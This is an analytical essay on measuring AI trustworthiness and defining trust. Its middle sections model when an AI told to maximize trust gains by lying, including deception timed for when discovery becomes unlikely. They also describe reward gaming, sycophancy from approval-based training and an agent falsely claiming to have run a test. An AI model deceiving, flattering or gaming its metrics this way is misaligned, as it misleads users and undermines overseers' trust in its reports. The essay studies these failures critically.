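A beats C on reliability and honesty, C beats B on reliability and user trust, and B beats A on honesty and user trust. So whichever assistant the hospital picks, another is better on two of the three measures.

Gordienko and colleagues found real cycles of this kind. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. When they searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics, they found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

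A Borda count, which gives points for each placing, never produces a cycle, but it fails the fifth condition. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history this way, then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither model's results had changed.

### What escapes the theorem

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't rule out combining scores with an average, which also uses the size of each score. But Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each voter prefers one option to another isn't enough to avoid the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between voters. For the hospital, that means being able to say how much honesty is worth a given amount of user trust. An average assumes an answer to that question, which is the one that made the hospital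 turn to rankings.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed a method that needs a weaker assumption. It gives every candidate grades such as "good" or "poor" and ranks candidates by their middle grade. If the hospital treated its original scores as grades, A would win with 0.95, ahead of C with 0.90 and B with 0.70. The method works only if "good" for honesty and "good" for reliability are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a closely related impossibility result holds when the standards behind the grades might differ widely. The middle grade can also hide a very low score, since A would keep its 0.95 even if its user trust fell to zero.

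Another way out is to drop the first condition, because not every combination of rankings occurs in practice. Suppose evaluators can line models up, say from smallest to largest, so that each measure peaks at some point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it. The smallest models might rank highest on speed and the largest on accuracy. If the number of measures is odd, pairwise majority then always gives a proper ranking. A different pattern prevented a cycle among the three original assistants, where A was first or last on every measure. The new version of B broke this pattern by moving A to the middle on honesty.

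Gordienko and colleagues tested pairwise majority on HELM's results for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. It gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of nearly 199,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, compared with 67% for random rankings. The rate was 100% with three accuracy metrics and 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. So voting is most dependable when the metrics measure the same thing in different ways, which is also when their rankings differ least. An accuracy test and a trust questionnaire probably have less in common than two accuracy metrics for the same exam.

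The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying Arrow's theorem to criteria instead of people. She argued that a person could have had different preferences, but a criterion can rank given options in only one way, so a rule need not handle every possible combination of rankings. Her objection works well for a hospital that already has all the scores, but less well for a standards body, which has to publish its rule before it knows how future systems will score.

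### Shortlists, lotteries and divided users

Several recent papers use voting theory to look for less than a full ranking. When pairwise majority doesn't produce a full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues look for a single model that beats every other. If there is none, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of the 80 datasets they tried from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 gave only a winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. With the new version of B, however, the hospital's shortlist would contain all three assistants. Gordienko and colleagues suggest choosing from a shortlist based on the application's priorities, so the hospital would again have to decide what matters most.

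*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that gives each system a probability of being chosen, set so that no rival would be expected to beat the random pick. In the hospital's cycle, each assistant would get a one-in-three chance. That treats the measures equally, but it would be hard to explain to a patient. The paper also shows that such lotteries can favour models that do very badly on some tasks or for some groups of users. Its own version guards against the worst case, which means deciding whose losses matter most.

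In these lotteries, as on many leaderboards, the voters are people comparing answers. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a single quality score can't represent users who want different things. If most users like warm answers and a large minority wants concise ones, the top three models could all give warm answers. The paper draws on proportional representation, so that a large group with similar tastes also has its favourites near the top.

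Evaluators also have to decide which metrics to include. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to replace a long list of metrics with a short one that represents it. Under one version of its rule, if a system comes first on 23 of 100 metrics, it must come first on at least two in the short list. This protects systems from an unlucky selection of metrics. But if 60 of the original metrics concern robustness, a representative short list may be weighted just as heavily towards robustness. Evaluators can require the short list to represent certain groups of metrics, but somebody has to decide what those groups are.

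### What the practical remedies give up

Minimum thresholds prevent a good score from making up for a dangerous one. Patients can also argue about "at least 90% of diagnoses right" more easily than about a weight of 0.3. But the hospital can make any of its three original assistants win by moving the thresholds. Requiring 0.5 on everything leaves only B. Requiring 0.8 on reliability and honesty leaves only A, and requiring 0.9 on reliability and user trust leaves only C.

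Thresholds also let a tiny difference in one score cause a large difference in the total. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, takes a weighted sum of ten scores, each out of 100, but caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or lower. If security had a tenth of the weight, an agent that scored 100 on everything else would get a total of 93 with a security score of 30, but a total of 30 with a security score of 29.9. *AgentAudit* describes its weights as defaults that still need calibrating against evidence.

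Dr Amin and Dr Brandt had opposite results that were hidden by the same average. Reporting a profile, with every score shown separately, avoids this problem but doesn't give an overall verdict. A hospital that can buy only one assistant still has to weigh the scores, and its staff may do so less carefully in a meeting than an evaluator would when publishing a formula.

A stricter rule ranks one system above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This gives up Arrow's requirement of a complete ranking. It puts D below the other three assistants but leaves A, B and C unranked against each other. It also tends to rank fewer pairs as measures are added. If the measures were unrelated and there were no ties, one system in a pair would beat the other on all three measures a quarter of the time, but on all ten only about once in 500 times. Even this rule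 depends on the assumption that a higher score is always better, which is doubtful for users' trust in a dishonest assistant.

Stakeholders could set the weights instead. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) criticises plain averages for ignoring what users care about, and proposes drawing weights from a range of preferences. The OECD describes a simpler method in which experts divide a fixed budget of points among the measures, though it warns that this becomes mentally taxing with more than about a dozen. Both methods make the value judgement more legitimate, but neither settles whose preferences count, or how much. Suppose patients give honesty half the weight, managers give user trust half, and each group splits the rest equally among the other measures. C wins if the hospital takes a simple average of the two sets of weights, but A wins if it counts the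 patients' weights three times as heavily as the managers'.

Finally, the hospital could test how much its choices affect the result. If it tried every possible set of weights in a weighted average, C would come first for about 54% of them, A for 45% and B for fewer than 1%, which is a good reason not to announce C as the clear winner. Some rankings are more stable. *FinTrace* (2026), which ranks 13 models on financial tasks, reports that the top three stayed the same when its researchers dropped metrics one at a time or rebalanced them. But *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that neighbouring ranks on public leaderboards often don't show that one agent is better than the other. Sensitivity analysis can show the hospital that a result depends on a choice, but the hospital still has to make that choice.

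### Leaving user trust out

The hospital's three rules give different winners only because user-reported trust is one of the measures. Without it, A scores higher than both rivals on reliability and honesty, so it wins by average, lowest score and pairwise majority, whatever the weights.

There is a good case for leaving users' trust out of a score for trustworthiness, because it isn't a property of the assistant. C bluffs more than half the time when it should admit ignorance, yet its users trust it completely, and this misplaced trust raises its average. A's users trust it too little. That matters to the hospital, since doctors may not use an assistant they distrust, but it is a reason to show them A's results rather than to buy C.

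## What happens when an AI is told to maximize trust

In 2022, Jan Kirchner, then a doctoral student in neuroscience, and Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes about the risks of AI, wrote an essay about giving an AI a single goal, to "maximize the total expected trust in it by human adults". They call a system with this goal a trust-maximizer. Their essay concerns artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. They argue that honesty might be the best strategy for a trust-maximizer, but they don't claim that such a system would be safe or that they know how to define or measure trust.

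### Why an AI might choose honesty

More power helps with almost any goal, so an advanced AI might lie to people who try to limit its power. An AI with trust as its goal has another reason to lie, because false promises can win trust quickly. But Kirchner and von Wendt argue that trust won this way is fragile, since one discovered lie can destroy trust that took years to build, whereas an honest system can stay honest indefinitely.

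People often lie to gain trust. Kirchner and von Wendt's explanation is that people usually want trust as a means to something else, and only for a while. A politician may need it until the election, and a scammer for even less time. If the lie comes out afterwards, they already have what they wanted. A trust-maximizer, however, would be worse off whenever it lost people's trust.

An honest trust-maximizer might also have reason to fight corruption and disinformation, because doing so could make people more trusting in general. But it would still seek power, and it might try to stop anyone from building a deceptive rival, since the rival could win trust faster. Kirchner and von Wendt accept that this could end with the AI ruling the world as a "benevolent dictator".

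### When lying pays

Whether honesty is the better strategy for an AI told to maximize trust depends on how likely people are to discover a lie and how much weight the AI's goal gives to future trust. The essay gives no numbers, but a small model with invented numbers shows how these two factors interact.

Suppose honesty earns trust of 0.7 every year. Deception earns 0.9 a year until someone discovers it, and 0.1 a year from then on. Let *p* be the chance of discovery each year. Let *d* be the discount factor, which says how much next year's trust counts compared with this year's. The total for honesty is:

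*H* = 0.7 + 0.7*d* + 0.7*d*² + … = 0.7/(1 − *d*)

A deceptive AI gets 0.9 this year. Next year it is either in the same position as before, with probability 1 − *p*, or stuck at 0.1 for good. Its expected total *V* is therefore:

*V* = 0.9 + *d* × [(1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × 0.1/(1 − *d*)]

To find the point where the two strategies are equally good, replace *V* with 0.7/(1 − *d*) and multiply everything by 1 − *d*:

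0.7 = 0.9(1 − *d*) + 0.7*d*(1 − *p*) + 0.1*dp*

*p* = (0.2/0.6) × (1 − *d*)/*d*

Here the AI gains 0.2 each year by lying and loses 0.6 each year after discovery, both compared with honesty. With a discount factor of 0.95, honesty is the better strategy only if the yearly chance of discovery is above about 1.8%. With a factor of 0.8, that chance has to be above about 8.3%.

| Strategy | Total trust, *d* = 0.95 | Total trust, *d* = 0.8 |
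|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Deception, 1% yearly chance of discovery | 15.4 | 4.3 |
| Deception, 5% | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Deception, 10% | 7.5 | 3.4 |

A 1.8% chance of discovery each year means a deception would last 57 years on average. Few human liars could expect to go undetected that long, so the argument for honesty looks fairly good for an AI that cares about the future and lies no better than people do.

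It looks worse if people forgive lies. One critic of the essay pointed out that people often keep supporting a favourite leader after learning that he lied. If discovery reduced trust only to 0.6, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would do better by lying unless the yearly chance of discovery was above 10.5%. Von Wendt replied that such followers don't believe everything their leader says, but trust him to serve their interests and would feel betrayed if he acted against them. That may well be true, but it suggests that a trust-maximizer could lie to people and keep their trust as long as it kept giving them what they wanted.

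The result also depends on how much trust honesty can earn. Kirchner and von Wendt hope that an honest AI could eventually win almost everyone's trust. If honesty earned 0.9 a year in the model, the AI would gain nothing by lying. But they also note that a rival could damage trust in an honest AI with false accusations.

### A system that gets better at hiding

The model assumes that the chance of discovery never changes, but an AI that improves itself would probably get better at deception. Suppose the chance is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance that nobody ever discovers the lie is then about 81%. Even in the distant future, the AI can expect trust of about 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.75 a year, and more before then. Honesty earns only 0.7 a year, so deception earns more trust whatever the discount factor. In this model, caring about the future no longer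 favours honesty once the chance of *ever* being found out is below 25%.

Kirchner and von Wendt see this danger and compare people facing a very powerful AI to a dog that can't understand its master's tricks. But they add that the AI would probably have to be honest for some time before it became that powerful, and that it is unclear what would then make it start lying. Under the model, it might start once the chance of discovery has permanently fallen below the threshold, because it can then expect more trust from lying than from honesty. Twenty years of honesty would therefore not show that the AI would be honest in the twenty-first year, because an AI waiting for the right moment would have the same record.

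Choosing the discount factor is also difficult. Kirchner and von Wendt worry that an AI that cared a lot about the far future might imprison everyone alive today to prevent a war, expecting later generations to be grateful. They suggest discounting future trust to prevent this, but heavier discounting makes lying more attractive. In the model, when the factor drops from 0.95 to 0.8, deception remains worthwhile up to a risk of discovery nearly five times as high.

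They also consider changing the goal to maximizing trust "while always being honest". This would work if someone could define honesty precisely enough, but then the honesty rule would be protecting people, and the goal of trust would add little protection.

### Several indicators instead of one

To train a trust-maximizer, developers would need a numerical measure of trust. Kirchner and von Wendt expect a single indicator to fail, so they suggest combining several, including surveys, how often people interact with the AI and whether they follow its recommendations. If developers used only surveys, the AI could bribe or force people to give favorable answers, as some autocrats do in elections. Only trust from clear-minded adults, free of drugs and psychological pressure, would count.

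What people say in surveys often doesn't match what they do, because people follow advice for reasons other than trust. An AI told to maximize trust could exploit whichever measure was easiest to influence. Suppose a hospital rewards its diagnostic assistant for the average of three scores: the doctors' answers to a trust questionnaire, how often they use the assistant, and how often they follow its advice. Each score is 0.7. If the assistant spread each diagnosis over several messages, doctors would have to use it more often, and the score for use might rise to 1. The average would then rise to 0.8, although no doctor trusted the assistant more than before.

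The hospital could instead reward the lowest of the three scores, which would stay at 0.7. No such rule is neutral, but this one would at least block that trick. Flattery is harder to block, because an assistant that agreed with each doctor's first guess might raise all three scores at once. Adding indicators doesn't help much if the same trick raises all of them.

An AI could also exploit the word "it" in the goal. An advanced AI might consist of many connected systems or make copies of itself, so Kirchner and von Wendt suggest measuring trust in a brand, such as Google. But they point out that the AI could then buy products that people already trust and put its own brand on them.

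A critic raised a more alarming objection, that the AI might win people's trust and then kill everyone before they could change their minds. If the developers measured the percentage of people who trust the AI, nobody would be left to lower it. Von Wendt answered that total trust is a sum over time and dead people add nothing to it, so the AI would have a reason to keep people alive and even to increase their number. This is a good answer for an AI that pursues the sum perfectly, but the critic was more worried about an AI still in training, which might settle on a bad strategy without finding the best one. Von Wendt agreed that this could happen.

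In the same discussion, von Wendt gave three further conditions that a trust-maximizer would have to meet to be beneficial:

1. A clear definition of trust that rules out fake trust, such as the trust of people the AI has drugged.
2. A reward that measures the different kinds of trust and combines them reasonably, which he called "easier said than done".
3. Some form of self-regulation that stops the AI from switching to deception for a small gain on some measure.

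Von Wendt thinks the third condition is achievable because people usually know when they have enough. But a system that turned down an easy way to raise measured trust would no longer simply be maximizing it.

Another critic said the essay had assumed away the interesting part, how to define trust in a way that resists gaming. Von Wendt had argued that trust has an advantage over other goals here, because gaming the measure would undermine "justified" long-term trust. But this helps only if the reward depends on whether trust is justified, which can't be determined from surveys and records of followed advice alone. Von Wendt conceded that he and Kirchner had left out the "hard part" because they had no solution.

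One suggestion was to replace trust with something easier to check, such as how often the AI's predictions come true. Von Wendt rejected this because even a light switch would then count as trustworthy. He and Kirchner had in mind something closer to a child's trust in her mother, which is partly emotional. It would be much harder for an AI to raise its prediction accuracy by charming people, but accuracy would not measure the kind of trust they cared about.

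### When groups trust different things

People also disagree about what makes an AI worth trusting. A critic warned that a trust-maximizer might divide humanity into two camps, one that saw it as a benefactor and one that saw it as an enemy. Von Wendt replied that this would conflict with maximizing trust among all people, so the AI would try to reconcile the two camps. His example was the brief period of unity he remembered in Germany after reunification in 1990.

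The critic answered that many East Germans had felt cheated by reunification, and that some conflicts are over things not everyone can have. If one group gains social status, for example, another loses it. Von Wendt accepted the point about resentment but thought that people can live with such conflicts if they consider the rules fair, as football teams do when they trust the referee.

Expecting an AI to reconcile divided groups may be too optimistic, and maximizing *total* trust doesn't require it to. Suppose an AI could earn trust of 0.65 from everyone, or 1 from 60% of people and 0.2 from the rest. The second option has a higher average, 0.68, so the AI would choose to divide people. Developers could change the goal to protect the group with the least trust, but they would have to decide how much of the majority's trust to give up for it.

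### When user approval became a training signal

AI companies have used people's approval, which isn't the same as trust, to train chatbots. The results show how a system can learn to please people instead of helping them, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy could also raise trust scores if people think better of an AI that agrees with them.

The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the case doesn't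 show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI did have several indicators. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The withdrawal could support Kirchner and von Wendt's view that trust won by deception is fragile, but this flattery was unusually obvious, and a subtler version might have lasted much longer.

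In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a version of Llama to get "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can add to a chatbot's message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. They first trained a smaller model on a million examples to predict which responses would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward. They kept the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

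In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, though helpfulness fell only slightly with the lower weight. The models' tone became more positive and bubbly. Users often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation. When the researchers optimized too strongly for the reward, the model learned to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

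Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their study is better evidence of gaming than of false agreement. It also shows that including helpfulness and safety in the reward doesn't necessarily keep them from declining as the weight on approval increases. The heart predictor sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely send hearts to a chatbot that refuses their requests.

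### How training magnifies a preference for agreement

Developers more often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this can make a model more sycophantic. Developers use the choices to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. In an idealised version of that training, each answer's probability changes like this:

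new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(*β* × reward)

Here *β* is how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose that before this training, a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it the other 80%. If agreement earns a reward one point higher than correction, the chatbot will agree about 40% of the time when *β* is 1 and 65% when *β* is 2. If correction earns the extra point, agreement falls to about 8% when *β* is 1. The training strengthens whichever preference the reward model has learned.

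Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correction did on the rest. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer on the others. So training on human preferences doesn't always encourage sycophancy.

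One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. With the right penalty, training provably would not increase sycophancy and would otherwise change as little as possible. But developers would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect when the chatbot agrees with them, and the chatbot might learn to fool the detector.

They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that confirms it. They did not test this. If they are right, training an AI to maximize trust could make it more sycophantic, because its reward would come from the people it talks to.

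### Is agreement always a bad sign?

An AI that agrees with a user who is right is being accurate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separate inappropriate agreement from other agreement. In three collections of human choices between answers, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

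| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. This counts against the simple theory that people teach chatbots to flatter them. The large figure for Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. That figure fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues but doesn't confirm it, because the collections differ in too many other ways.

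Replacing users with an AI judge may not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with such instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers chose these values because they were likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions. Still, anyone who asked an AI judge to reward "trustworthy" behaviour would need to check how the judge interpreted the word.

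Giving a model information about the user can also increase sycophancy, without any further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. An AI told to maximize trust would have good reason to gather information about its users, and these results suggest that this information could make it more likely to tell them what they wanted to hear.

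### Would longer-term approval be better?

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, much as Kirchner and von Wendt want an AI to care about trust over time. Han and colleagues also chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings with the long term in mind. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But hearts still led the model to produce empty farewells.

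A longer-term measure would discourage flattery that users eventually see through, but would do less about errors they never discover. If a chatbot agrees with someone's mistaken view of a quarrel with a friend, and the friendship ends, that person may stay satisfied with the chatbot for years.

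## Definitions by contract and by principle

Von Wendt said that a trust-maximizer would need a definition of trust that ruled out fake trust. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues had proposed one a year earlier in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They ask exactly what a person trusts an AI to do, and whether that trust depends on the AI's ability to do it. They don't reduce trust to a single score. Others have tried to organize the subject with a set of principles, or by letting each field keep its own meaning of "trust".

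### Trusting an AI to keep a contract

A contract, in this sense, is any behaviour that a user might count on, such as flagging dangerous combinations of drugs. It doesn't have to be a legal document. The idea builds on Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment. Jacovi and colleagues define the main terms in four steps:

1. An AI is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
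2. A person trusts the AI to keep the contract if they perceive it as trustworthy to that contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does.
3. This trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether changing the AI's ability to keep the contract could, in theory, change the person's trust.
4. A person distrusts the AI if they perceive it as untrustworthy to the contract and therefore don't accept that vulnerability. The distrust is warranted if the AI's inability to keep the contract causes it.

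The fictional doctor can then trust the assistant to identify routine infections but distrust its drug recommendations because they might favour a sponsor. Naming the contract, like naming the task, settles part of the dispute about how much the doctor trusts the AI, but the hospital still has to decide which contracts matter most.

The doctor's doubt about the company is harder to fit into Jacovi and colleagues' definitions, which don't cover trust between people. They count trusting a model because one trusts its developer as that kind of trust. The hospital could turn the doubt into a contract about the assistant, such as "never ranks a sponsor's drug above a better one", and test whether the assistant meets it. But no test of the current assistant could settle the doctor's doubts about next year's update.

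Step 2 requires the person to perceive a risk. A doctor who believed that the assistant could never be wrong would therefore not trust it by this definition, although most people would say that this doctor trusts it too much. It would be more natural to require that the risk exist, whether or not the person perceives it.

The requirement is more useful as a check on experiments. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven datasets from ERASER, a benchmark for research on explaining language models' answers. They found only two or three in which the task took enough work to make a person depend on the AI and a mistake could do harm. They conclude that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. The hotel-review experiment may not meet the requirement, because its payments were tiny.

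Jacovi and colleagues also reconsider what it means to trust an AI to be correct. Imagine an assistant that classifies 50 of 100 moles correctly, no better than a coin toss. If its mistakes are random, it is useless. But if it gets 45 of 50 right on photographs from one clinic and 5 of 50 right on photographs from another, a doctor who knows this can accept its answers for the first clinic and ignore them for the second. They conclude that trust in correctness is trust that the user can see the patterns that separate right answers from wrong ones.

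Dr Dahl lacked this. Dr Dahl knew that the assistant was right 80% of the time, but not which advice to reject. As a general rule, though, it seems too strict. An assistant that made one random mistake in a thousand would show no such pattern, and a doctor could still sensibly trust it to be correct.

### Would the trust change if the AI did?

The third step rules out trust that does not depend on how well the AI performs. Doctors who trust an assistant because of its polished interface would trust it just as much if its diagnoses got worse, so their trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy. Trust based on a soothing voice or a habit of agreeing with the doctor would be unwarranted for the same reason.

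The test also suggests a way to measure warranted trust. Researchers would measure a person's trust, make the AI better or worse at keeping the contract, and measure trust again. The bigger the change, the more of the trust was warranted. A hospital could do this with past cases, so that no patient was at risk, and secretly replace an assistant that was right 90% of the time with one that was right 60% of the time. Dr Costa, who was good at spotting wrong advice, might go from 6 to 3 on a seven-point trust questionnaire, while Dr Dahl stayed at 6. Ferrario and Loi describe trust as not monitoring, and they consider this account compatible with warranted contractual trust, so the hospital could also record how often each doctor checks the assistant's work.

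However, Dr Dahl's trust might still be warranted if it came from reading an independent trial of the original assistant. If the assistant had been worse, the trial would have shown it, and Dr Dahl would have trusted it less. The trust therefore depends on the assistant's ability, as the definition requires. Secretly swapping in a weaker assistant would not reveal this, because Dr Dahl would still be relying on the old trial. To test the trust fairly, the hospital would have to repeat the trial with the weaker assistant and let the doctors read the results.

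Another gap in the definition is that it requires trust to change when the AI's ability does, but doesn't say in which direction. If a worse assistant repeated more of the doctor's own mistakes, the doctor might trust it more. Jacovi and colleagues surely don't want to call that trust warranted, but to exclude it they would need to add that trust must rise and fall with the AI's ability.

A more basic objection is that good evidence doesn't always depend on the thing it is evidence for. A good interface can be some evidence of a good model, because a rich company may be able to afford both. Jacovi and colleagues accept that the two can go together, but call trust based on the interface unwarranted because improving one doesn't improve the other. Yet people sensibly take an umbrella when the barometer falls, although the barometer doesn't cause the rain. The stricter rule makes more sense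 when someone has a motive to tamper with the evidence, as a company does with its own interface.

Trust can therefore match an AI's trustworthiness by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust, and notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. For example, a doctor might trust an excellent AI assistant only because it looks good. This does no harm while the hospital uses that assistant, but the doctor would trust a worse one just as much if it looked as good.

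Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the AI reaches its decisions and finding that it reasons as it should. A dermatologist might gain this trust by learning that an AI assistant looks at the shape and width of a mole, but a patient who doesn't know what to look for in a mole could not gain it that way, however clear the explanation. Extrinsic trust comes from the AI's behaviour. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, the AI's record in use or its results on test cases, and this evidence is only as good as the evaluation behind it. Test cases have to resemble the cases the AI will meet later, and passing them has to show that the AI can keep the contract.

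Those conditions are harder to meet with language models than with the classifiers that were common in 2021. Step 1 concerns only whether an AI is *capable* of keeping a contract, and Jacovi and colleagues think this is enough because an AI has no real intentions. With a simple classifier, there is little difference between what it can do and what it does. But an AI agent that falsely claims to have run a test may have been capable of running it. For such systems, the definition should depend on whether the AI would keep the contract, including when it detects no sign that it is being tested.

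### A contract that nobody has written

A diagnostic assistant has a fairly clear job, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't. For example, a doctor might ask a chatbot to shorten a letter that gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug, and the chatbot might return a clear letter half as long with the wrong dose still in it. The chatbot kept its contract if the contract was to shorten the text, but broke it if the contract was to help the doctor write to patients safely. The doctor never chose between the two, and may not have thought about the difference until the patient fell ill.

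Jacovi and colleagues allow for implicit contracts but insist that anyone discussing trust in an AI make the contract explicit. They also want developers to state which contracts their models keep, so that users don't count on one the developer never meant to keep. This would help with foreseeable problems like the wrong dose. No developer could list everything people might ask a chatbot to do, though. A broad contract, such as "acts in the user's interests", would cover every case, but people would disagree about whether the chatbot had kept it.

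Developers could also make trust easy to earn by promising very little. If a chatbot's only contract were to answer in complete sentences, users could be fully justified in trusting it to do that. Requiring trust to be warranted therefore protects users from being charmed into trusting a system, but it doesn't ensure that the contract covers what they care about.

*Trust in AI* (2022) proposes scoring each contract by how likely an evaluator thinks the model is to fulfil it, given evidence about the model's behaviour. This makes contractual trustworthiness measurable, at least as a judgement. But a single task may involve many contracts. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of keeping each of 20 contracts, and its failures are independent, the chance that it keeps all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If its failures tend to happen together, the chance could be much higher, so the separate scores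 don't determine whether to use the chatbot. The paper recommends considering many contracts' scores, along with the risks and consequences, when deciding how closely people should supervise the AI. That decision requires weighing contracts against one another, and there is no neutral rule for doing so.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that calibrating trust is valuable for well-specified decisions but too limiting for the open-ended ones people increasingly use AI for. It recommends that people and AI tools uncover and negotiate the uncertainties together. In the letter example, the chatbot could ask whether the doctor also wanted it to check the dose, so some of the contract would emerge from the conversation. However, an AI that helps write its own contract could also persuade the user to accept a weaker one.

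*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) includes the developer, which Jacovi and colleagues leave out. It distinguishes competence trust, which concerns the trustee's ability, from alignment trust, which concerns whether the trustee will act in line with the user's interests and values. Users can have either kind of trust in an assistant, its developer or both. The fictional doctor has competence trust in the assistant but little alignment trust in its developer. These categories describe the doctor's mixed feelings better than a contract with the assistant alone does. But "alignment" is again a promise broad enough that people can disagree about what it covers.

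### Six principles and the evidence for them

Everett and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "trust in AI" but, instead of choosing one, offer six principles to guide research.

Engineers can make a system safe and reliable, but they can't program people to trust it, because people form their own impressions, often from irrelevant cues. The evidence is mixed on whether people trust a system more when they can see how it works. People even disagree about how accurate the same system is. Regulators therefore can't assume that certifying a product will make the public trust it.

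A survey that Everett and colleagues cite mainly for other reasons supports the second principle, that trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Of these, 66% said they regularly used AI on purpose and 58% saw AI systems as trustworthy, but only 46% were willing to trust them. At least 20% must therefore have used AI regularly without being willing to trust the kind they were asked about. That wasn't always the kind they used, since Gillespie and colleagues asked some people about chatbots and others about AI in healthcare or hiring.

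In 17 countries, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024, while the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. Treating use as a sign of trust would therefore have given the wrong direction of change. Some of these employees may have had little choice, since half of those surveyed felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI.

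According to the third principle, trust in AI is about both morality and performance. Everett and colleagues point out that autonomous weapons could be more efficient than human soldiers, but people strongly distrust their use in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. If only performance mattered, greater efficiency should make people trust them more. The principle could have turned out false, for instance if ratings of a system's morality had not helped predict trust once researchers accounted for how well people thought it performed.

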